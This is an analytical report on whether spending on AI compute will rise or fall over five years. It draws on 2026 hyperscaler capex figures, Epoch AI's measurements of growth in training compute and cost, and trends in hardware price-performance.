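# Forecasting whether spending on AI compute will rise or fall over five years

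## What "AI spending on compute" means and where it stands

Compute is the computing work that goes into training and running AI systems. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on a computer. AI developers, cloud companies, governments and universities pay for compute either by buying chips and the buildings to house them or by renting time on chips. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, probably most of it for AI.

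Whether spending on AI compute will be higher or lower in five years depends on whose spending is counted, whether the dollars are adjusted for inflation, and whether "lower" means below today's amount or below the recent trend. Two people who agree on every fact can still give opposite answers if one means the cost of a single model and the other means spending on all the world's data centres.

### Four quantities, four payers

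The narrowest measure is what a developer pays for the largest training run, the single long computation that produces a model. Estimates usually amortise the hardware, which means they count only the share of its price that matches the share of its working life the run uses. Suppose a company buys a cluster of chips for $6 billion, expects it to last six years, and trains a model on it for three months. The run uses one twenty-fourth of the cluster's life, so its amortised hardware cost is $250 million. A forecaster who confuses this figure with the $6 billion purchase price will be off by a factor of 24.

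A developer's yearly compute budget covers the final training runs, the experiments that come before them, and answering users' requests afterwards. Developers without large data centres of their own spend much of this budget renting compute from cloud companies, using revenue and investors' money.

Another kind of spending is the capital expenditure, or capex, of the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Capex is what a company spends on long-lived assets, and the hyperscalers pay for it from their operations and, increasingly, from borrowing. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of cloud companies' spending, records that Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years and its data centres seven to 40 years.

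The last type of budget belongs to the ordinary academic researcher, who uses grant money to pay for cloud hours or a share of a university cluster. These budgets are tiny compared with the others, and researchers have to accept the market prices that result from the big buyers' demand.

The four overlap, so adding them together would count some spending more than once. Amazon (2026) lists OpenAI and Meta, itself a hyperscaler, among the customers that signed new cloud agreements with Amazon in the third quarter of 2026. When OpenAI rents Amazon's chips, the same hardware counts once in Amazon's capex and again, as rent, in OpenAI's compute budget.

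These measures can also move in opposite directions. If a cloud company spends 20, 40, 80 and 160 on servers in four successive years and then 120 in the fifth, its capex falls by a quarter that year. But if the servers last six years, they are all still running, and the stock in use has grown from 300 to 420. Its customers can keep using more compute, and spending more on it, while its capex falls. A developer might hold the cost of its largest run flat while doubling its total budget, if it thinks the extra money is better spent on experiments or serving users. And when large buyers bid up the price of chips, a researcher on a fixed grant gets less compute for the same money.

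### From compute to dollars

One identity connects the money to the machines:

spending = compute bought ÷ price-performance

Price-performance is the amount of compute one dollar buys, measured in FLOP per dollar, so dividing the compute bought by price-performance gives spending. The same division works for growth factors. If the compute bought in a year grows fourfold and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much as the year before, spending grows by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.9. Subtracting the percentages is inaccurate at growth rates this high, since 300% less 40% is 260%, but spending rises by only 186%. If price-performance keeps growing 1.4 times a year, an unchanged budget buys 5.4 times as much compute after five years.

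A dollar can also come to buy less compute, and in 2026 it bought less memory. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, expects memory chips to take 47% of the big cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, partly because contract prices have soared, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). The 68% is hard to reconcile with Alphabet's accounts, in which servers and networking gear of every kind made up about 65% of spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter, but memory's share is clearly rising. In May, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) attributed about $25 billion of the $190 billion Microsoft then planned to spend to rising component costs, which increase the dollar total without adding compute.

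Growth rates in this field often come as doubling times, the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. With a doubling time of *d* months, the yearly growth factor is 2 to the power 12/*d*. A doubling time of 3.4 months means a quantity grows about 11.5 times a year, six months means fourfold, and two years means 1.4 times. Over five years, a quantity that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 200,000-fold, while one that grows by 84% a year, doubling in nearly 14 months, grows 21-fold.

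### Slowing down is not the same as falling

Suppose yearly spending has just doubled, from 50 to 100. Here are four ways the next five years might go.

| | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | 100 | 210 | 460 | 1,060 | 2,540 | 6,350 |
| Slower growth | 100 | 160 | 220 | 270 | 300 | 310 |
| Fall, then recovery | 100 | 160 | 120 | 150 | 230 | 310 |
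| Lasting fall | 100 | 160 | 120 | 100 | 90 | 80 |

In the second row, the growth rate drops every year, from 60% to about 3%, yet spending still reaches a new high each year. A prediction that spending can't keep doubling would be correct in the second, third and fourth rows, so even a good argument for it isn't enough to choose among them. To do that, a forecaster needs separate reasons to think buyers will spend less than they did the year before.

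TrendForce made the same distinction in August 2026. It expected capex growth at nine cloud companies to slow in 2027 because the base had become so high, but said this did not suggest a decline. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* summarises TrendForce's October figures, in which growth slows from 106% in 2026 to 60% in 2027, but the yearly dollar increase rises from about $490 billion to more than $540 billion.

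The second and third rows of the table both end at 310 but take different paths. The answer to "Will spending be higher in year five than now?" is yes for both rows, but the answer to "Will spending fall in any of the next five years?" is yes for only one. A lender whose loan comes due in year two cares about the path, while someone estimating how much compute the world will have by year five cares about the sum of the yearly amounts, which is 1,260 in one row and 970 in the other.

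A forecast also needs to specify whether it uses nominal dollars, which are what companies pay, or inflation-adjusted dollars, which remove the general rise in prices. At 3% inflation, prices rise by about 16% over five years, so spending that stays level in nominal dollars falls by about 14% in real terms. That difference is negligible next to a 21-fold rise, but it could decide a close call between a small rise and a small fall. Nominal dollars make a forecast easy to settle because companies report and plan in them. Anyone who does adjust for inflation should use a general price index, because adjusting for chip prices would turn the series into something close to a measure of compute instead of spending.

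### Capital expenditure in late 2026

Hyperscaler capex is the only one of the four quantities that outsiders can follow every quarter. Fitzgerald puts the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion for July to September 2026, up 22% on the previous quarter and 84% on a year earlier. The table shows that quarter alongside the companies' full-year 2026 guidance, which is what they tell investors to expect. Microsoft's January figure is Fitzgerald's estimate, and the totals are sums of the rows.

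| | Third quarter of 2026 | 2026 guidance, as of January | 2026 guidance, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | $140bn or more | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $210.2bn | $630–660bn | $720–740bn |

The companies' own accounts match these figures, apart from some differences of definition. Meta reported $34.91 billion, including principal payments on finance leases (long leases that accounting rules treat much like purchases), according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same numbers as Fitzgerald for Alphabet and Microsoft. Amazon's earnings statement reports operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4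 billion for the year to September. The difference, $210.7 billion, is what it spent on property and equipment after sale proceeds and incentives, up from $115.9 billion the year before. Its plan to spend $220 billion in 2026 fits that pace.

Published figures differ mostly because some count leases and others don't. Fitzgerald's figure of $78.7 billion for Amazon's quarter includes finance leases, while *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's call with investors, gives $75.9 billion. Microsoft's total is $45.2 billion, but *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (格隆汇, 2026), from a Chinese financial-news service, gives its cash capex as $39.4 billion. Taking the smaller figure for each company puts the four companies' combined spending for the quarter at just under $202 billion.

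The choice of definition changes the level of spending by about 4%, but it can change the growth rate far more. Microsoft's cash capex more than doubled in a year, while its total capex rose by only about 30%. The 30% figure assumes total capex of roughly $35 billion a year earlier, inferred from Fitzgerald's growth rates for the group and for the other three companies. A forecast of "Microsoft's capex" that doesn't specify the measure could be right by one and badly wrong by the other.

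Guidance has mostly risen during 2026, though Microsoft cut its figure from $175 billion to $170 billion in October. Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion for the quarter, according to Bishop (2026), *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, but it fell short because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. Spending can therefore fall below plan even when demand hasn't weakened, so a single quarter is a poor test of whether the trend has reversed. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, and their guidance implies roughly $205–225 billion for the last quarter, about as much as they spent in the third. That remainder is approximate because Amazon's guidance is for cash capex, while the running total includes leases.

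TrendForce's wider count covers nine companies: the same four plus Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In October it forecast that they would spend $957 billion in 2026, about $220–240 billion more than the guidance of the four. In August the five American companies made up nearly 90% of the nine-company total, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). If that share still holds, the Chinese companies account for about $100 billion of the gap, and the remaining $120–140 billion must be Oracle's spending plus whatever TrendForce adds to the other companies' own guidance. The $957 billion is an analyst's forecast, so it is less firm than a sum of company plans.

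TrendForce's estimate for 2026 has also risen a long way in a year. The first, in *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025), was over $520 billion for eight companies, excluding ByteDance. By February, *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026) put the same eight at over $710 billion. With ByteDance added, the estimate rose to $830 billion in May, $887 billion in August and then $957 billion. Some of the latest upward pressure comes from prices and timing. TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 because systems cost more, parts are scarce and suppliers want payment in advance, according to 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026). Advance payments make cash spending happen earlier but don't speed up chip deliveries.

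### How much of the capex is for AI

None of these totals separates AI from everything else. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, points out that Amazon's $220 billion includes robots, semiconductors and satellites. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, accounted for $51.1 billion of the third quarter's $78.7 billion, which is 65% and not the 73% his text gives. Even that division runs many ordinary websites and databases. Amazon says only that the $94.8 billion rise in its yearly purchases "primarily reflects investments in artificial intelligence".

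The other companies break their spending down by type of asset instead. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft put about three-quarters of its capex for the quarter into short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs. GPUs do most AI work, but CPUs are general-purpose processors used by every kind of customer. The rest of the capex includes buildings, which may hold either.

About 75% of hyperscaler capex in 2026, or about $450 billion, goes to AI, according to a table on an engineering society's blog, IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026). This estimate deserves little weight because an AI search tool generated the table, and the $450 billion is three-quarters of a $602 billion total from November 2025. Guidance has since risen well above that total.

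Total capex still allows a rough minimum estimate of AI spending. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies' capex was about $250 billion in 2024, some of it already for AI. If their non-AI capex in 2026 is no higher than that total, then at least $470–490 billion of this year's $720–740 billion is for AI, or about two-thirds. The assumption could be wrong, since higher memory prices also raise the cost of ordinary servers and Amazon is still adding satellites and robots, but it leaves a fair amount of room for non-AI capex to have grown since 2024.

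Capex also misses some AI spending. Meta is paying 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas. Its partners are paying the rest, about $33 billion, and Meta will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. If more companies build this way, their reported capex could level off while the amount of computing capacity being built for them keeps growing.

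## Measuring how fast compute and its cost have grown

Hyperscalers' capital spending covers other business as well as AI. Researchers have a longer and cleaner record of the compute and cost of single training runs, which is a narrower measure. Since 2020, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year. Estimates of cost growth include 2.4 and 3.5 times a year, both from the same research institute. Over five years, the lower rate compounds to an 80-fold increase and the higher rate to a 525-fold increase.

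### From a list of models to a growth rate

Estimating growth starts with choosing which models to count. Most of the figures below come from *Data on AI Models*, a database of more than 3,000 models kept by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. In this database, a model counts as "notable" if, for example, it advanced the state of the art, was cited many times or had over a million monthly users. A "frontier" model is one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it came out.

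The next step is to estimate how much compute each model took to train. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis that started this line of measurement, estimates this in two ways for AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. The first method counts arithmetic operations. AlexNet's training made 90 passes through 1.2 million images, with 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. The method doubles that total because each step is two operations, then triples it because learning from an image takes about three times as much work as classifying it. The second method multiplies the hardware's speed by its running time. Two GPUs, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations a second, ran for five and a half days at an assumed 33% of full speed. Both methods give a little under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

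Many developers no longer publish such details. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how to infer a model's compute instead, by comparing its scores on standard tests with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch labels an estimate "confident" if it is 90% sure the true value is within a factor of 3, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 31. The estimate for GPT-4, the 2023 OpenAI model that is a reference point for many cost trends, is labeled "speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports.

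The growth rate then comes from fitting a straight line. If compute grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year:

log₁₀(compute) = *a* + *b* × (release date in years)

The slope *b* is in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. The yearly growth factor is 10 to the power *b*, and the doubling time is about 3.6/*b* months. A slope of 0.7 means fivefold growth a year and a doubling time of 5.2 months.

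The last step is to calculate an interval for the slope. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) used a method called the bootstrap. They drew models at random from their list, allowing repeats, to make a new list, then refitted the line. They did this 1,000 times and reported the range that held 95% of the slopes. Each time, they also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between a half and two to allow for errors in the estimates. This kind of interval accounts for scatter and random error, but not for the possibility that the list contains the wrong models, which has caused most of the disagreement since 2018.

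### Measurements since 2018

OpenAI picked 15 well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program from October 2017 that taught itself the board game Go. Sevilla and colleagues recount that Alex Lyzhov then added seven newer models and found that growth had nearly stopped. GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier.

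Sevilla and colleagues studied 123 systems and found that compute doubled every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022. Their data was consistent with OpenAI's over the same years, giving a doubling time of 3.7 months from AlexNet to the end of 2017. Growth looks much faster when the measurement period ends at AlphaGo Zero than when it starts there. They preferred to describe two trends, one for ordinary models and one for a group of unusually large corporate projects that began in late 2015, whose compute doubled every 9.9 months. But the large group had only 16 models, which the researchers chose by eye before setting a numerical threshold to match. They said other interpretations were possible.

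Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero's compute at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/200 of the figure implied by OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase. Calculated from the two end points alone, the doubling time is 3.3 months with OpenAI's figure and 5.8 months with Epoch's. A likely reason for the difference is that most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into playing games against itself to generate data, which an estimate can include or leave out.

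In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with 333 estimates and recommended summarizing the growth in compute per training run as 4 to 5 times a year. Among frontier models, growth had averaged 5.3 times a year since 2010, but a line with a bend fitted better than a straight one in every bootstrap sample. Growth slowed to 4.2 times a year after the bend, in about 2018, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9. That estimate excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, and including them lowers it to 3.3. Epoch suggested, without much confidence, that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so they could grow quickly until they reached about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters.

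As of its last update on 5 November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* reports that compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6) for language models that ranked in the top five by compute. It reports that training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year.

| Measurement | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
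| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 98 milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 16 large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 333 notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top ten at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top ten at release | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Top five language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

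### Putting a price on a training run

*Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (Epoch AI, 2023) estimates the training cost of 124 systems released between 2009 and 2022 by dividing each system's training compute by price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys. To calculate price-performance, Ben Cottier divided a chip's top speed by its price, then multiplied by 35%, the share of top speed that training achieves in practice, and by an assumed working life of two years.

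Using the average price trend for GPUs, Cottier found that costs rose by 0.51 orders of magnitude a year. For the 48 systems whose actual chips were known, he found 0.44. A weighted mixture of the two estimates gave 0.49, or about 3.1 times a year, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.56 orders of magnitude. For the 25 large-scale systems, growth was only 0.2, or 1.6 times a year. Cottier attributed much of the difference to the AlphaGo programs, which were so expensive for their time that later models seemed modest by comparison. He also pointed out that such a difference in growth rates can't last, because ordinary models would soon cost more than the large ones.

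Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, built up the costs in more detail, using models in the top ten by compute at release between October 2015 and December 2023. They costed them in three ways:

- **Hardware and energy.** They took the price of the chips, servers and networking, charged part of it to the training run and added electricity. For 41 models, this cost grew 2.4 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9.
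- **Cloud rental.** They multiplied the hours of chip time by what a cloud company would have charged. For 36 models, growth was 2.5 times a year (2.1 to 3.1). The costs themselves were about twice as high on average, partly because rental prices include the cloud company's profit.
- **Whole development.** For GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, they added research staff and the compute used for experiments. They assumed that development took between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run.

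AI chips made up 44% of hardware and energy costs on average, other server parts 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%. Of the total cost of developing the four models, computing hardware was 47–64%, staff 29–49% (including shares in the company) and energy 2–6%. A forecast of spending on compute therefore shouldn't start from the total cost of developing a model, since up to half of that can be staff pay.

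The two methods that produced growth rates agree closely, but the hardware-and-energy method relies on estimated purchase prices for Google's AI chips, TPUs, which Google rents out but doesn't sell. Excluding the models that used TPUs raises this method's estimate of cost growth from 2.4 to 3.0 times a year (2.4 to 3.7), based on the remaining 22 models. Excluding them changes the estimate more than switching from purchase prices to rental prices does.

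### Why a run costs far less than its cluster

Cottier and colleagues put the hardware used to train GPT-4 at $800 million and the amortised cost of the run at $40 million, including energy. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear, and they counted only the value lost during the run. A three-month run therefore uses up about 8% of the cluster's value at the start of the run, which is a smaller share of the original price if the chips are no longer new.

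Other assumptions give quite different costs. For the $6 billion cluster and three-month run in the earlier example, a six-year working life gives a cost of $250 million, Cottier's two-year life gives $750 million, and depreciation at 28% a year gives about $480 million. But if a researcher applies the same rule to every model, all the costs change by the same factor and their growth rate stays the same, so growth rates are more trustworthy than the cost of any one model.

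Amortised cost also rises when runs last longer, even if nobody buys more chips. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. If their cost grew by a factor of 3.5 a year, the value of the hardware in each run grew by a factor of only about 2.5. Cottier and colleagues also found 2.5 when they estimated purchase prices directly, but they used an older and broader set of models, so the match may be partly luck. A growth factor closer to 2.5 than 3.5 is therefore a better starting point for forecasting chip purchases from training costs.

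### How the choice of models changes the answer

Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting a line only to record-holders, although those are the runs people care about, because a few unusually large projects can dominate the result. In their data, the compute of record-setting models after 2015 doubled about once a year with the two AlphaGo programs included, and about every seven and a half months without them.

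Small samples also make growth estimates uncertain. Epoch AI found that training compute for OpenAI's main GPT models had grown 10.9 times a year, but with only five models the 90% interval ran from 4 to 63. Each version before GPT-5 had been about 100 times larger than the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but GPT-5 reversed that trend in 2025. Estimates over short periods are uncertain too. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch estimated growth of 4.4 times a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8.

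The estimated growth rate also depends on how the frontier is defined. Epoch used to count models that stood well above others released around the same time, but switched to the top ten in 2024. On the same data, the old rule gives growth of 3.7 times a year and the new one gives 5.3. The exact cut-off matters much less, since any choice from the top five to the top 20 gives between 5.2 and 5.4.

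Selecting models by a fixed compute threshold gives a worse estimate of growth. *Historical Baseline* (2026), an automated analysis of Epoch's data for a personal project, finds that compute has grown sixfold a year since 2018 for top-ten models but only twofold for models above 10²³ FLOP. In the early years, only a few very large models passed that threshold. Later, middling models passed it too and pulled the average down.

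The same project finds that cost has grown 2.5 to 4.9 times a year since 2018, depending on which of Epoch's cost columns it uses, and attributes the spread to how cost is measured. That conclusion goes too far. One column covers 74 models and the others only 22 and 27, so some of the spread must come from comparing different models.

### Why Epoch gives both 2.4 and 3.5

Epoch AI still gives cost growth of 2.4 times a year on its page about training costs, while its dashboard gives 3.5 with no derivation. The 3.5 may come from dividing the dashboard's fivefold annual growth in compute by the improvement in hardware. Epoch has published hardware gains of 1.35 and 1.49 times a year for different periods, which give 3.7 and 3.4. This doesn't explain why the two cost figures differ, because 2.4 multiplied by either hardware gain is well short of 5.

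The training-cost page also lists 59 models with their costs, so it is possible to test the explanations directly. Straight-line fits to the logarithms of those costs give these results:

| Models in Epoch's cost list | Number | Growth in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| All, September 2016 to December 2023 | 51 | 2.4× |
| All, September 2016 to July 2025 | 59 | 2.7× |
| All, January 2020 to July 2025 | 38 | 4.6× |
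| Five largest language models at release, January 2020 to July 2025 | 29 | 3.9× |

Using only models released through the end of 2023, as the 2024 study did, gives the same growth rate of 2.4. Adding newer models raises the rate only a little. Starting in 2020 instead of 2016 raises it a lot, and keeping only the leading language models, as the dashboard does for compute, partly reverses that increase. The last row has a 90% interval of about 3.1 to 5.0, which includes 3.5. The start date and the choice of models therefore explain most of the gap, so there is no need to assume that Epoch changed its costing method or that spending suddenly accelerated after 2023.

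The start date has such a large effect because several early runs were expensive for their time. AlphaGo Zero cost about $600,000 in 2017 and OpenAI Five cost $4 million in 2019, while many models from 2020 and 2021 cost $100,000 or less. Including the early runs raises the start of the trend line, which makes the estimated growth slower.

Neither number is wrong, but they describe different things. The 3.5 covers leading language models since 2020 and includes some catching up from a low base. The cost of the most expensive run has grown more slowly. From OpenAI Five to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 at an estimated cost of $500 million, the record cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. Starting from GPT-3, at $2 million in May 2020, the factor is 2.9. Each of these rates depends on only two cost estimates, so an error in either one can change it substantially. If the estimate for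 Grok 4 is off by a factor of three, the 2.9 could be anything from 2.4 to 3.6. A fair summary for the largest run is growth of about 3 times a year, with a range of 2.4 to 3.5. Epoch's costs are in 2023 dollars, so growth in nominal dollars is slightly faster.

There is less evidence on how fast developers' wider budgets have grown. Epoch AI says only that AI development budgets have been growing by a factor of around 2 to 3 a year.

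All these rates describe growth up to 2025 better than growth in 2026. *Historical Baseline* uses a May 2026 copy of Epoch's data, in which only two models from that year had a known amount of compute. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that, in data up to July 2026, the record cost had risen only about tenfold since GPT-4, to roughly the level Grok 4 had reached a year earlier. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have been more than eight times the size of Grok 4 by November 2026. No run that size is known, which could mean that growth has slowed or that developers have stopped disclosing enough for anyone to tell. Training-run data can't show which explanation is right, so the capex figures are better evidence on spending in 2026.

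## Allowing for cheaper hardware

Spending on compute grows more slowly than compute when hardware gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the latest estimate, puts growth in AI chips' performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. But its data end in December 2025, and chip rents and component costs rose in 2026. Cheaper hardware also doesn't always reduce spending, because buyers may respond by buying more.

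### What price-performance measures

Published figures usually divide a chip's speed by its price. For instance, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides a GPU's operations per second by its price in 2024 dollars. Converting this to FLOP per dollar requires assuming how long the chip will work and what share of its top speed it will reach, as in Cottier's cost estimates. An H100, the Nvidia chip that led sales in 2023 and 2024, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and cost about $26,000 in 2025. If it works for four years at 35% of top speed, each dollar buys about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

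Estimates differ partly because some researchers use purchase prices and others use rents, which rise and fall with demand. Epoch AI uses purchase prices. For Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, it uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. This is one reason Google's TPU v6e appears almost six times as cost-effective as an H100, though customers who rent a v6e don't get that price.

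Chips also run faster on numbers stored with fewer bits. Our World in Data measures speed on 32-bit numbers to compare old and new chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* cites a 2019 analysis by Bergal in which price-performance doubled every 4.4 years with 32-bit numbers, every 3.0 years with 16-bit numbers, and every 1.8 years with 16-bit numbers and circuits that multiply and add in one step. Epoch distrusted the last figure because it came from only nine data points. Epoch's latest estimate multiplies speed by the number of bits, so a chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones scores the same on both. The 49% is therefore probably too low for a developer who is switching to 8-bit training.

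The 49% figure is probably too high for someone buying a whole cluster, because it covers only the chip and not the server or network around it. Cottier and colleagues found that chips made up about half of hardware costs. If chips gave 49% more performance per dollar while everything else cost the same per unit of compute, the whole system would improve by only about 19%. The real figure is likely to be higher, since faster chips need fewer servers for the same work. All these estimates use top speeds from specification sheets, so they miss any change in how much of that speed buyers achieve.

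### Estimates used in forecasts

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018, long-run trend | 1.2 years | 1.78× | 18× |
| Carey, 2018, recent trend | 3.6 years | 1.21× | 2.6× |
| CSET, 2022, fast case | 2 years | 1.41× | 5.7× |
| CSET, 2022, main case | 4 years | 1.19× | 2.4× |
| Epoch AI, 2022, 470 GPUs | 2.5 years | 1.33× | 4.1× |
| Epoch AI, 2022, GPUs used in AI research | 2.1 years | 1.40× | 5.3× |
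| Epoch AI, chips bought 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 1.49× | 7.3× |

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) assumed that compute would become ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years. The 4-year figure was the average over the previous quarter-century, and the 12-year figure was the more recent trend. Carey then calculated how fast the cost of the largest experiments was growing, but confused years per tenfold increase with tenfold increases per year. The compute used was growing by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year and its price was falling by 0.08 to 0.25, so costs were growing by 0.78 to 0.95. That is a tenfold increase every 1.05 to 1.3 years, slightly faster than Carey's 1.1 to 1.4.

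*AI and Compute*, a 2022 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the assumed rate of hardware progress hardly mattered. If compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, the cost of the largest model would pass US GDP in June 2026 with no hardware progress, in November 2026 if price-performance doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two. Hardware progress makes more difference when compute grows more slowly, as it has since the paper was published.

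Epoch's 2022 study fitted a trend to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The 26 that researchers commonly used for AI improved faster than the rest, but Epoch suspected this was partly because laboratories had started buying better chips. It recommended a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

The latest estimate covers 24 AI chips and weights each by how much buyers spent on it, which suits a spending forecast better than a list of everything on sale. The fitted growth rate for price-performance is 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), or 45% in nominal dollars. Price-performance grew only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, it rose about 2.5-fold, or 1.4-fold a year, a little below the fitted rate. An average of 1.4-fold a year therefore remains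 a reasonable assumption for five years, though it could be badly wrong for any single year.

### From compute growth to spending growth

Dividing the fivefold yearly growth in training compute by 1.4 gives spending growth of about 3.6 times a year.

That rate applies to single training runs. For the whole market, the better starting point is the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which Epoch AI finds has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024. Dividing by 1.49 gives spending growth of about 1.7 times a year. Epoch's sales table shows similar growth for 2025, when spending on AI chips grew 1.6 times, from about $120 billion to $196 billion in 2025 dollars. The chips sold that year had 3.1 times the total performance of those sold in 2024, and 1.9 times the performance per dollar.

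By the same division, spending would fall only if purchases of compute grew more slowly than price-performance. If price-performance grows 1.4 times a year and purchases grow 20% a year, spending shrinks by 14% a year. For spending to be lower in five years than it is now, yearly purchases of compute would have to grow less than 5.4-fold over that period, or less than 7.3-fold if price-performance grows 1.49 times a year. If purchases grew 2.5 times a year, they would grow almost 100-fold. Growth would have to slow a great deal for spending to fall, but buyers could still buy five times as much compute as they do today and spend less.

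### When hardware gets more expensive

Price-performance can also get worse. CSET warned of this in 2022, when shortages had pushed some GPUs to two or three times their retail price.

GPU rents rose in 2026. Nebius, a neocloud (a newer company whose main business is renting out AI chips), raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17–21% from 1 October (Scott, *Nebius (NASDAQ*, 2026). A customer paying the new rates gets about 15–17% less compute per dollar. Rents outside the hyperscalers rose again in November, by 4.4% for the A100 (from 2020), 6.7% for the H100 and 10.9% for the newer B200 (EconoTimes, *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November*, 2026).

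The level of rents is harder to determine than their direction. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual neocloud transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. A forecaster who switched from the transaction index to the advertised rate would record a 29% rise even if rents had not changed.

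Spot prices for memory, which are prices for immediate delivery, moved in different directions in November. The price of a standard DDR5 memory chip rose 1.7%, its second monthly rise in a row, while the price of NAND, used for storage, fell 15%, its third monthly fall. Large buyers mostly pay contract prices, and AI chips use a specialised kind of memory, so the fall in NAND doesn't mean that AI servers are about to get cheaper.

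In October, TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 capex growth from 50% to 60%, partly because of higher server and component prices. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) also reports that TrendForce expects AI server revenue to rise more than 90%, from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion, but shipments to rise only about 36%. The average server would therefore cost about 41% more. Some of that extra money pays for better machines, and if the average server sold in 2027 does more than 1.41 times the work of one sold in 2026, compute still gets cheaper. According to its accounts, Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled in a year mainly because it sold more of them, which is a reason not to attribute too much of the growth to prices.

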